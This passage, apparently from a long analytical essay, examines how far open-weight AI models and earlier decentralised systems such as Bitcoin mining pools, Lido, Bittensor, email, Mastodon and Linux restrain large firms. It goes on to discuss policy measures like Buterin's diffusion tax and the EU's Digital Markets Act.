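These figures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's uneven results fit this concern. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of programming tasks, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But on ProgramBench, which requires a model to rebuild a whole program, it scored 31.5% against 65.0% for a closed model, according to the Korean post. On a set of very hard academic questions, the scores were 39.4% and 65.8%.

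Evidence from actual use also suggests a wider gap. Agent Arena ranks models by how real users respond while a model works on their tasks, for example whether they praise it or have to correct it. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that after more than 17,500 sessions Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall.

All of these comparisons also leave out models that the leading companies have not released. Raschka points out that those companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag behind public models is what matters to ordinary customers, but someone worried about what a company could do with its best model should assume a longer lag.

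### The hardware a strong open model needs

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality, but that is still far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold.

Nvidia's B200 chip has up to 192 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed model needs at least eight of them, and even eight leave little room for the text it is working on. Eight B200s cost about $50 an hour to rent, or roughly $440,000 a year. The uncompressed model needs at least thirty.

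The model has a mixture-of-experts design, so it uses only about 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4%, for any one token. This saves a great deal of computation, but all the parameters have to stay in memory because the next token may use different ones. Running the machine therefore costs almost as much for one user as for hundreds, which favours organisations with many users.

Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) gives Moonshot's price as $10 per million tokens of output. At that price, a clinic that generates 5 million tokens a day would pay Moonshot $50 a day, leaving aside the smaller charge for input. Renting eight B200s around the clock to run the model privately would cost $1,200 a day, or 24 times as much. That ratio would fall if the clinic, or a group of clinics sharing the machine, had enough work to keep it busy.

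Most organisations will therefore use an open model through a company that hosts it. The host can record requests or cut off a customer, just as OpenAI can. But several companies can host the same model, so a customer can switch hosts without changing models, which customers of closed models often can't do.

Smaller open models need much less hardware. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, has a version with 31 billion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models of this size were a year or less behind the leading models. Someone with a desktop computer can therefore have complete control over a model that is about a year out of date, but a model three months out of date requires a small server room or a rented equivalent.

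### The falling cost of a given ability

The same level of performance becomes cheaper every year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise an Epoch AI study that looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different times. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If a task costs $1 million today and this rate continues, its cost after two years will be:

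$1,000,000 / 13² ≈ $6,000

The cost of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Costs fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a given score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. For an ability already two years old, a cost of $1 million would fall to about $45,000 over the next two years, or remain somewhat higher if the decline continued to slow. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a general decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, which would reduce the cost to between $10,000 and $40,000 over the same period.

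Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what useful work costs. A firm that uses AI to prepare tax returns also has to pay someone to check them, and that person's wages do not fall 13-fold a year. Some AI companies also sell at a loss, so part of the price decline could reverse if investors stopped covering their losses.

A falling price does not necessarily spread control either. In Roodman and Bye's main example, the cost of scoring 75% on a science exam fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. OpenAI made both models. The second made this ability affordable to far more people, but they still needed OpenAI's permission to use it.

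### When an older model is enough

For some purposes, only a model's absolute capability matters, rather than how it compares with other models. An open model that can recognise pneumonia on an X-ray will still be able to do so after a richer hospital buys a better one. The same is true of a model that helps a tenant understand a lease or tutors mathematics in a village school. Cheap older models can bring these users most of the benefit of AI, and the benefit grows each year even if the lag behind the frontier never shrinks.

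Other purposes are contests, in which the result depends on how capable a model is relative to the opponent's. If the tenant's dispute goes to court, the tenant may lose even with a sound legal argument, because the landlord's newer model may find a precedent that the tenant's model missed. Trading shares, defending a computer network and trying to win votes are also contests.

A lag of a few months can be a substantial handicap in a contest. Mozilla analysed data on how long a task models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. For closed models that length doubled every 5.5 months, and open models were about 4.4 months behind. At any moment the best closed model could therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of:

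2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the length doubled in half the time, the same lag would put open models behind by a factor of three. Mozilla also found that the length was doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months, so at these rates they would catch up on this measure.

Money can decide a contest even when both sides have the same model. Suppose that one attempt by a model has a 1% chance of finding a weakness in the other side's case. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

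1 − 0.99^n

Publishing a model's weights does not reduce the advantage of being able to pay for more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a good answer, a tenant who can afford only one has that 1% chance, while a landlord has a 63% chance with 100 attempts and over 99% with 500. These figures exaggerate the advantage somewhat, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things and somebody has to recognise the good answer among the bad ones.

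Falling prices do not make the tenant equal to a richer opponent either. When the cost of a $1 million task drops to $6,000, the tenant may be able to afford it, but an opponent who still has $1 million can carry it out about 170 times. Stewart, in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents, programs that work through a task on their own, could soon be running if they used cheap models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. An organisation that kept the same machines over that year would have lost nearly four fifths of its share of the total.

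### Where the next open model comes from

A few companies train almost all of the strong open models, and each can decide to stop releasing them. Meta published its Llama models for years, but its Muse Spark model of April 2026 was available only through Meta's own service, according to Epoch AI's data. Alibaba has also withheld some of its Qwen models while publishing others.

Some companies have instead moved towards publishing weights. Mozilla reports that a major American developer resumed publishing weights in the summer of 2026, and that politicians in Washington debated banning open models but decided against it. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

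Publishing a model brings a company attention and outside developers, but it also lets other hosts sell the same model. This trade-off may change as these companies grow. Huxiu reports that Moonshot's annualised revenue had passed $1 billion by August 2026, and that the company is preparing to go public while planning an even larger model. New shareholders might ask why it gives away its main product. Moonshot already keeps each new model to itself for a short time before publishing it, and it could lengthen that delay without announcing a change of policy.

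Open models may also depend on closed ones through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than working out good answers independently. At $25 per million tokens, for example, a billion tokens of answers would cost $25,000.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

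People disagree about how much the technique has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice.

Moonshot attributes the improvement in Kimi K3.1 Pro to much more reinforcement learning, in hundreds of subject areas. The model's lead over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench suggests that Moonshot did more than imitate Astra, though it could also have trained on other models' answers, and one public test is weak evidence. If the American official is right, closed developers could slow the open models considerably by detecting and blocking the accounts that collect answers for distillation. Blocking them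 would make less difference if distillation is only one factor.

Chips give the American government more direct leverage over Chinese developers. Export rules already limited sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Two weeks earlier, TechNode carried a report that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent under pressure from the American government.

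Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, an article in The Business Times. A simple calculation shows what that could do to the lag. If a model is r months behind when it comes out, and the next one follows after T months, the average lag over that time is:

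r + T/2

If r is three months, as for Kimi K3, the average lag is six months when a new model comes out every six months, and nine months when one comes out every year. This assumes that no other company publishes a better model in the meantime and that chip shortages do not make each new model weaker, though they probably would.

Chinese chips can replace only part of what the rule might take away. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. TechNode relayed a report that DeepSeek plans to train its next major model on Huawei's chips, which would be a good test of whether a leading open model can do without American hardware. Some companies evade the rules instead. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

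American users would also be affected if the Chinese companies fell behind or stopped publishing. The best open model would then be Amazon's Ergo, and on Raschka's figures that change would have increased the lag from three months to six.

### Survival, independence and restraint

Open models are likely to survive because too many people hold copies for any company or government to remove them all, and because they have enough paying users to support a hosting industry. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. That is twice the volume OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume may have grown since then. Cloutier and colleagues think the open models of 2026 are the first to be useful for serious commercial work.

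Independence is more limited. An organisation with the weights and its own machines stays independent only until the model is too old for the work. A model that was three months behind would be two years and three months behind after two years without a new release. That might not matter much to the cassava farmers, but a company defending its network against newer models might need a replacement sooner. An organisation that uses a host is even less independent, although it can survive the loss of any one supplier.

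Restraint is weaker still, and so far works mainly through prices. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model was three points behind the leading closed one on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. A closed developer that charges much more has to offer something better. Epoch AI argues that no company can profit for long from a fixed level of ability, because a similar model will soon run on a personal computer. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fears that this competition could destroy the leading companies' profit margins.

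Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. A customer who wants last year's ability at a low price can often buy it from OpenAI. Open models may be part of the reason for that low price, but so is competition from other closed developers, and nobody has separated the two effects.

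The threat of losing customers to open models can restrain a closed developer's conduct as well as its prices. If the developer began to spy on its users or slant its models' answers, users who noticed could switch to an open model that was good enough for their work. The threat is weakest where users need the best model, and it does not apply to models that a developer keeps for its own staff.

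## How earlier decentralised systems fared beside large firms

Open-weight models have been useful for serious commercial work for only a short time, so they offer little evidence about what happens over decades. Older decentralised systems offer more. People have exchanged email through an open protocol since the early 1980s, programmers have shared the Linux operating system since 1991, and Bitcoin has run since 2009. All three still exist, but in most a few organisations now do much of the work that the designers meant to divide among many.

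### Why Bitcoin miners pool

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose record of payments, the blockchain, is stored on thousands of computers instead of at a bank. Miners compete to add each new block of transactions by guessing the answer to a mathematical puzzle. The winner receives 3.125 new bitcoins plus the users' fees, and the software adjusts the difficulty so that somebody wins about every ten minutes.

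A small miner can wait a very long time to find a block. Albrecher, Fouque and Goffard (2025), in *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools*, consider a business with 800 mining machines, which would cost about €800,000. The business would supply 0.005% of the network's computing power and find about 0.22 blocks a month. It would earn nothing in four months out of five, while still paying for electricity and staff. The owner of a single machine would wait about 300 years on average for a block.

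Miners therefore join pools. A pool's manager chooses the transactions for the next block, and the members search for a solution together. They send the manager "shares", which are near misses that prove how much work each member has done. Under a widely used scheme called pay-per-share, the manager pays a fixed sum for each share, whether or not the pool finds a block. The members get a steady income, and the manager takes on the risk in return for a fee.

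Large pools can bear that risk more easily. If a pool finds n blocks in an average month, luck typically moves the total up or down by a fraction of about:

1/√n

A pool with 1% of the network's computing power finds about 43 blocks a month, so its income typically varies by 15%. A pool with 25% finds 1,080, and its income varies by 3%. The smaller pool needs a bigger reserve relative to its size to keep paying members through unlucky months, even if its machines are just as good.

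*Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools*, a theoretical study of this market, predicts that the process will limit itself. Miners can divide their machines among several pools, and larger pools charge higher fees, so they should grow more slowly. Pool shares give this prediction only partial support:

| Period | Two largest pools | Six largest pools |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Under 30% | Under 65% |
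| 2019–2022 | About 35% | About 75% |
| December 2023 | Over 55% | 90% |
| October 2026 | 48% | 85% |
| October 2026, with AntPool's associates counted as part of it | 58% | 95% |

The figures up to 2023 come from b10c.me's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), which identifies the pool behind each block from the tag and payment address that pools usually leave in it. The later figures come from Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* and cover a single week of 1,008 blocks, of which Foundry mined 26.6%, AntPool 21.0%, F2Pool 16.4% and ViaBTC 9.8%.

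Foundry had about 30% in April 2025, so the largest pool's share has fallen somewhat, as the theory predicts. But chance alone can move a weekly share by a percentage point or more, and the two leaders still have a much larger combined share of the network than in 2017. The week's shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 1,620, equivalent to about six pools of equal size.

### How many pools make their own decisions

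The figure of six equal pools may be too high. b10c.me's *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024) compared the instructions that pools send to their members and found that several smaller pools were using much the same lists of transactions as AntPool, which suggests they were passing on AntPool's work under their own names. mainnet.observer's *Mining Centralization Index (with proxy pools)* puts AntPool and these smaller pools at about 40% of the network in May 2024. Counting them as one pool raises the index for October 2026 to about 2,150, the equivalent of fewer than five pools of the same size.

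*Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?* (Kumar, 2026) complicates this picture. Kumar examined 124,395 blocks from June 2024 to November 2026, of which AntPool mined 19% and the whole group 31%. AntPool began accepting four new kinds of transaction in June 2025, but seven of the eight associated pools studied never did, so they can't simply have been copying AntPool's current lists. Kumar thinks they probably shared older software. The eighth, Braiins Pool, accepted all four within two days in the summer of 2026. The group could be one decision-maker with two sets of software or several pools with a common supplier, and outsiders cannot tell which.

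Kumar also asked who decides which valid transactions get into blocks. The candidates are the volunteers who maintain Bitcoin Core, the program most participants run; the operators of thousands of computers, called nodes, that pass transactions along; and the pools.

Bitcoin mining pools acted first when a change earned them money and was easy to make. In July 2025, pools with half the network's computing power were accepting transactions with fees below the old minimum, although no node passed on such transactions by default. Bitcoin Core released a version that allowed them 43 days later. These transactions earned the pools 3.1% of their fee income. Four other changes protected users of Lightning, a system for quick payments built on Bitcoin, but brought pools at most 0.016% of their fees. Pools with half the computing power took 8 to 20 months after release to adopt these changes.

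Some node operators tried to keep large pieces of data out of the blockchain. When miners with half the computing power had begun to accept such data, 69% of reachable nodes still refused by default to pass it on, but it got through anyway. The number of nodes is therefore a poor measure of who controls this part of the system. Nodes do have power over the more basic rules. If a mining pool awarded itself extra coins, every node would reject its block.

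The pools' power to censor payments is also limited. If pools with 95% of the computing power leave out a payment, the other 5% still find a block every 200 minutes on average, so the payment is only delayed. To stop it, pools with more than half the power would also have to refuse to build on any block that contained it. A pool with 40% could do some damage alone, since it has about a one in two chance of outpacing all the others for six blocks, according to b10c.me. Members could punish such a pool by moving their machines to another, if they noticed and cared enough.

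Newer systems let each miner choose the transactions in its blocks and still share income with a pool. ForkLog reported in May 2026 that AntPool, Foundry, F2Pool and others, which together have at least 75% of Bitcoin's computing power, had joined the working group for one such system, Stratum V2. In June, a miner used it to build a block on the main network for the first time. Joining the working group commits a pool to very little, however. Kumar found too few miners choosing their own transactions to measure them separately.

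Bitcoin has done better against pressure from outside. According to *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025), data from several mining pools put China's share of Bitcoin mining at about 44% shortly before its government banned it in 2021. The measured share then fell to zero for two months and returned to 22%. Miners can disguise the internet addresses used to estimate these figures, so some may never have stopped. In either case, the network kept running despite the ban.

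Miners would find it harder to do without their suppliers. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026* notes that AntPool belongs to Bitmain, the dominant manufacturer of mining machines. Miners who leave AntPool may still have to buy their next machines from Bitmain.

### Ethereum staking and Lido

Ethereum, the blockchain that Vitalik Buterin co-founded, relies on deposits, known as stakes, instead of the computing power that Bitcoin uses. Validators lock up ether, Ethereum's currency, and vote on new blocks. They earn interest and can lose part of their deposit if they break the rules.

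Running a validator normally takes at least 32 ether, worth about $75,000 in October 2026, and a computer that stays online. Lido accepts deposits of any size and passes them to professional operators. It gives each depositor a token representing the deposit, and they can sell the token or borrow against it while the ether stays locked. The token is easier to sell when more people hold it, so Lido's size attracts more depositors.

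Four Pillars, a research firm, puts Lido's share of all staked ether at 32.5% in May 2022. Ethereum needs votes from two thirds of the stake to make a block final, so anyone who controls more than a third can prevent this. Critics wanted Lido to limit its growth. Alex Svanevik, a member of the organisation that governs Lido, replied that a more centralised or malicious company could then overtake it (Shen, 2022).

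Lido's share of staked ether fell even though no limit was imposed on it. The share was 24.4% in August 2025, according to *Figment Outpaces Rivals in Ether Staking Growth, Lido's Decline Eases Dominance Concerns* (2025), and 20.7% in June 2026, by Four Pillars' count. Over four years, the ether in Lido roughly doubled, from 4.1 million to 8.6 million, but the total stake more than tripled.

In December 2025, when Lido had about 24% of staked ether, Buterin argued that this was less worrying than the same share held by one company. Dozens of separate operators run Lido's validators, and depositors have a veto. Holders of 1% of the ether in Lido can delay a decision by its governing body by locking up their tokens in protest. If holders of 10% do so, the decision has to wait until they have had a chance to withdraw. Buterin did not conclude that Lido could safely take all of the stake.

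There are good objections to this defence. Lido's governing body chooses most of the operators, so many have a reason to please it. The veto protects depositors, who could conceivably profit from an abuse that harmed other users of Ethereum. Anyone can become an operator through a separate programme, but Lido caps that programme at 5% of Lido's stake. The programme reached the cap in December 2025, when it held only about 1% of all staked ether.

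As Lido's share fell, it lost deposits to exchanges and to services for large institutions, AMBCrypto reports. Will Shannon, who manages Lido's arrangements with operators, says in Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026) that the dominance of the exchanges Coinbase, Kraken and Binance is "a lot scarier for the health of the network", though he has an obvious interest in that comparison.

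Ethereum's total stake was 43.8 million ether at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). A month later, one listed company, Bitmine, had staked 5.2 million ether, about 12% of the September total, according to EconoTimes' *Bitmine Immersion Technologies Values Staked Ether (ETH) at $12.3 Billion* (2026). A government could pressure a listed company's directors much more easily than dozens of operators in different countries.

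### Votes that follow wealth

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) governs Lido. Its members vote on proposals with tokens they can buy and sell, and programs on a blockchain can carry out the results automatically. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues explain in *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) that most DAOs give each token one vote. They identify concentrated ownership, low turnout and a drift back towards central control as the main obstacles to democracy in DAOs.

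Low turnout and concentrated token ownership make each other worse. If the owners of only 10% of the tokens vote, someone with just over 5% of all the tokens can win every vote. A person with a few dollars' worth of tokens has little reason to study a proposal, but an investment fund with millions at stake can pay someone to do it. Holders can delegate their votes, which raises turnout but gives the delegates more power.

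A DAO cannot easily give each person one vote, because a blockchain records wallets and anybody can create a thousand of them. Tokens are harder to fake, so designers allocate votes by token. A DAO could check identities, but it would then depend on whoever did the checking.

Voting may also rely on a central service. Balietti and colleagues note that many DAOs avoid transaction fees by voting on outside platforms such as Snapshot. These votes do not take effect automatically, and the people with access to the DAO's programs may decline to carry them out.

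Bittensor, the network that rewarded participants in the Covenant-72B training run, applies weighted voting to AI. It consists of subnets, each a market for one task, such as generating images or answering questions. Miners do the task, and validators score their work. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), Bittensor had 128 active subnets in March 2026, and its main token, TAO, had a total market value of $3.4 billion. Miners and validators each receive 41% of a subnet's new tokens, and its owner receives 18%.

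A validator's influence depends on how many tokens it has staked, including any that other holders have entrusted to it. The network reduces unusually high scores to the level that validators with half the stake support. Suppose three validators hold 60%, 20% and 20% of a subnet's stake and score a miner 2, 8 and 9 out of 10. The network lowers the 8 and the 9 to 2. Validators also earn more when they agree with the majority of the stake, which discourages careless scoring but gives small validators a reason to copy large ones.

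Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets in the 64 subnets that were active up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have colluded to control a majority of the stake. Miners' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with their performance scores (0.1 to 0.3).

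Another of their measures, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, looks less extreme. The median subnet scored about 890, equivalent to eleven holders with equal shares. The measures differ because thousands of nearly empty wallets make the richest 1% look more dominant but barely change the index. Neither measure shows how many people are involved, since one person may own twenty wallets and one validator's wallet may hold the tokens of hundreds of supporters. Subnets became less concentrated as they aged and attracted more participants. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI.

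The data end just before a major redesign in February 2025. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new tokens among the subnets. The division now depends on how much all holders stake in each subnet, so the older figures may not describe the 2026 network well. Lui and Sun suggest capping how much stake can count in any wallet, but a rich holder could avoid the cap by opening more wallets.

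### Email

Anyone can run an email server without a licence. Servers exchange messages using a published protocol, so a person running one at home can write to a Gmail user. But most people use a few large providers, especially Google and Microsoft.

Spam is a large part of the reason. Criminals change their methods constantly, so a provider needs staff and software to recognise the latest ones. If this costs $2 million a year, a provider with 10,000 mailboxes pays $200 for each, and one with a billion pays a fifth of a cent. A large provider also receives more spam, which improves its filters.

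Spam filters give the large email providers power over everybody else. A server with no history looks suspicious, so its messages may go straight to the junk folder. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require bulk senders to prove which domain their mail comes from and to keep complaints low. These precautions are sensible, but two companies were able to impose them on bulk senders worldwide even though email runs on an open protocol.

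The email protocol still lets an organisation that owns its domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, move its mail from Google to another company without having to tell its correspondents. Someone whose address ends in gmail.com has to give it up when they leave. The ability to switch modestly limits how badly a provider can treat business customers that own their domains.

### Mastodon and Bluesky

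Mastodon is free software for running a social network on many independent servers. A person with an account on one server can follow people on the others, and each server's owner sets its rules. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, a large number of people joined Mastodon, but many later left. Mastodon had roughly a million monthly users in 2025, while Meta reported 400 million for its rival network Threads.

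Newcomers to Mastodon have to choose a server before they know what the choice means. In 2023 Mastodon made joining easier by directing people to the large server that its developers run. People could still choose another server, but such a default steadily adds to the largest server's share of users. Users who move later can take their followers but not their old posts.

Meta has connected Threads to the protocol that Mastodon uses, so people can follow some accounts across the two networks. If Meta cut the connection, Mastodon's servers would keep working, but their users would lose some of their audience. Many servers blocked Threads before it connected. Mastodon is therefore among the most independent of the systems described here, but its independence has done little to change how Meta treats its own users. A law requiring large networks to connect with smaller ones could give the smaller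 ones more influence.

Bluesky shows how an open design can coexist with central operation. Its design lets different organisations store posts, collect them from across the network and provide the app that displays them. In late 2025 it had about 40 million registered users, nearly all with accounts on the Bluesky company's own servers. Most had no reason to go to the trouble of moving their accounts.

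That design had a practical effect in August 2025, when Bluesky blocked its app in Mississippi because it objected to a state law on checking users' ages. The decision did not bind other apps built on the same protocol, so some people in the state could still reach the network. Few people had used the ability to leave before, but it proved useful then. It existed only because someone else had already built and paid for an alternative.

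### Linux

Linux began as one student's project and now runs most of the world's cloud servers, every Android phone and all 500 of the fastest supercomputers on the standard ranking. Large companies are its main users and supply most of its labour. The Linux Foundation, which raises money for the project, reported in 2017 that developers paid by their employers to work on Linux had made more than 80% of recent changes.

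Competition among these companies helps keep any one of them from taking over. Intel, AMD and Arm each want Linux to work well on their own chips, and if one of them stopped contributing, the others would still need the software. The licence adds legal protection by requiring anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes. Linus Torvalds, who started the project, has the final say over the official version, but anyone who disagrees can copy the code and start their own version.

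Huawei's experience shows that a free operating system does not make a phone maker independent when a large company controls the services people use with it. In 2019 the American government restricted companies from supplying Huawei, and Google withdrew its app store and other services from Huawei's new phones. Google could not withdraw Linux or the open part of Android, and Huawei kept making phones, but its sales outside China fell sharply because customers there wanted Google's apps.

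Governments can also influence who runs a project. In October 2024 the Linux project removed about a dozen maintainers with links to Russia, citing legal requirements. The removed maintainers could still copy and change the code, but they no longer had a say in the official version.

Linux restrains large firms in one respect, because a cloud company cannot charge much more than its rivals for an operating system they can all use without a licence fee. But Amazon and Google also built much of their power on Linux, because it saved them from depending on Microsoft. They publish some of their improvements to it but keep control of the data centres.

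### Where control gathered again

The three degrees of coexistence give quite different results for these systems:

| System | Survival | Independence from large actors | Restraint of large actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Yes, even after China's ban | From any one government; much weaker for mining machines | Makes payments hard to block |
| Ethereum and Lido | Yes | Partial, as listed companies and exchanges hold more of the stake | Depositors can delay or block Lido's decisions |
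| Bittensor | So far | Weak where a few holders control a subnet | Little sign of any |
| Email | Yes | Good for running a server, poor for getting mail delivered | Owners of domains can change provider |
| Mastodon | Yes, at a small size | Strong | Very little |
| Bluesky | So far | Weak for most users, who rely on one company | Other apps can ignore its decisions |
| Linux | Yes | Strong for the code, weaker for services built on it | Limits what firms can charge for an operating system |

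Most of the systems on this list need someone to operate a shared service every day, and control has concentrated among those operators. Large operators can keep machines running, absorb bad luck and stop abuse at a lower cost per user. Mining pools, which began as a way to smooth income, and email providers, which began as a way to avoid looking after a server, both became powerful without having to change the protocols they used.

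Linux has avoided much of this because each user runs a separate copy. A hospital's Linux server does not become less secure when a stranger installs Linux badly, so nobody has to police all the users. Open-weight models resemble Linux when people run their own copies, and email when people use them through a host. A network whose members train a model together has a harder problem because it has to pay strangers and detect bad updates during training.

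Convenience also favours large operators, even where small ones cost no more. People tend to accept the default server, the familiar exchange or the pool with the best dashboard, because the benefit is immediate and the risk to the network is remote. Each choice is reasonable and adds little to the overall concentration. Voting could in theory correct the result, but where voting power depends on wealth, the people who gained most from concentration have the most votes.

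Competition has reversed some of these trends. Lido's share fell by more than a third in four years, and Foundry has lost some of its lead. But other large companies often took their place, so the leader's share alone would give too hopeful a picture. Changing operators is also easier in Bitcoin or Ethereum than in most markets, because the new operator uses the same ledger and money.

### How AI differs from these systems

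None of these systems needed a frontier model's budget before it could be useful. A volunteer can run a Mastodon server for a small monthly fee, and Linux grew through thousands of small improvements that each worked at once. Small contributions towards training a frontier model aren't useful separately, so people have to pool their money and computing first, and whoever organises the pool may end up in control of it.

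Bitcoin covered a large part of its costs by creating money that people wanted to hold. At the early October 2026 price, it paid miners about $1.2 billion a month in new coins. That is a large sum for a system without an owner, but Anthropic alone was spending almost three times as much on compute. Bittensor tries to fund AI in the same way, and all its TAO tokens together were worth about as much in March 2026 as Anthropic spent in a month of the third quarter. Bittensor could not have raised that much, because selling so many tokens would have driven down the price.

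The large firms in these earlier cases also improved their products only about as fast as people could do the work. Linux's volunteers could catch up with a commercial rival because both sides relied on human programmers, and Google could not use Gmail to develop a better version of it. AI companies are beginning to automate their own research, so the leading company's product may help it extend its lead. Email, Linux and Bitcoin had years to recover from mistakes because no competitor was improving fast enough to make them obsolete in the meantime.

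## Rules and institutions that divide power over AI

Most older decentralised systems did little to restrain the large firms beside them. Governments, professional bodies and big customers can sometimes do more. They can pay for a public alternative, refuse to buy what a company sells, or make the company open its products to competitors. These measures leave large AI developers in place but limit what they can do with their position.

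### Forcing companies to share

In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, Vitalik Buterin argues that technology used to spread from leading organisations to others with little help from governments. Employees took their know-how to new jobs, and competitors took products apart to see how they worked. Software has weakened this process, because a company can let a billion people use a program that none of them can inspect or change. Buterin wants governments to force more diffusion, meaning the spread of technology, know-how and control.

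Common standards make it easier to leave a supplier. Buterin's example is the European Union (EU) rule requiring phones to have the same charging socket, so people can change brands and keep their chargers. Many AI companies already accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a software firm can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. Switching is harder for a person who has used one chatbot for two years, because that chatbot holds their old conversations and preferences. A law could require companies to export these in a form that a competing chatbot can read.

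Non-compete agreements stop people who leave a company from working for its competitors, so limiting these agreements helps know-how spread. California has long refused to enforce them, and former OpenAI employees were free to found Anthropic there. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some of its British staff to non-competes lasting up to a year. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a researcher who waits a year may have little to teach a new employer. But many researchers want to work where compute is plentiful, so free movement mostly spreads know-how among companies that are already large.

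Buterin also proposes a tax that rises with how proprietary a product is and falls to zero if the company shares the technology. A simple version would be:

tax = r × R × (1 − s)

Here r is the top rate, R is the company's revenue in the country, and s is the share of its technology it has published. With a top rate of 10% and revenue of $20 billion, a developer that had published nothing would pay $2 billion. If the tax office counted published weights as half of the technology, publishing them would save $1 billion. The developer would publish them only if it expected to lose less than $1 billion in profit as a result. Buterin compares the tax to the EU's carbon charge on imports, which foreign producers cannot avoid by staying abroad.

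The tax office would have trouble measuring s. It would have to decide how much weight to give the training data, and a developer might publish an old model to reduce the tax on its new one. Governments might also want to exempt models they consider too dangerous to publish.

The last of these proposals is interoperability without permission, which means making one firm's product work with another's without the other firm's consent. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this "adversarial" interoperability. Examples include ad blockers and, more recently, AI assistants that log into a customer's Amazon account and do the shopping. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over such a tool in November 2025. A legislature could protect toolmakers from these lawsuits. Small firms would then not have to wait for a large one to cooperate, though the large firm could keep changing its website to break their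 tools. It would also become harder to tell a helpful assistant from a criminal's program.

### Europe's interoperability law

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) takes the more orderly approach of requiring large companies to let others connect. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses need to reach their customers. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The first gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024.

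Meta must let other messaging apps connect to WhatsApp free of charge if they serve EU users and encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected in November 2025, twenty months after the duty began. Group chats followed in December 2026. *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* (Stan, 2026) reports that so far only BirdyChat, now called Balsio, supports group chats, and that Meta has named no major rival as a partner. Signal and Threema declined to connect because they feared for their users' privacy.

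WhatsApp users also have to turn the feature on before they can join such a group. If one user in five has done so, the chance that four friends chosen at random can all join is:

0.2⁴ = 0.16%

Real friends influence one another, so the true chance would be higher. Even so, someone who leaves WhatsApp for Balsio has to persuade each friend to change a setting.

European Commission staff published figures on several other duties with the review. The table combines them with later news.

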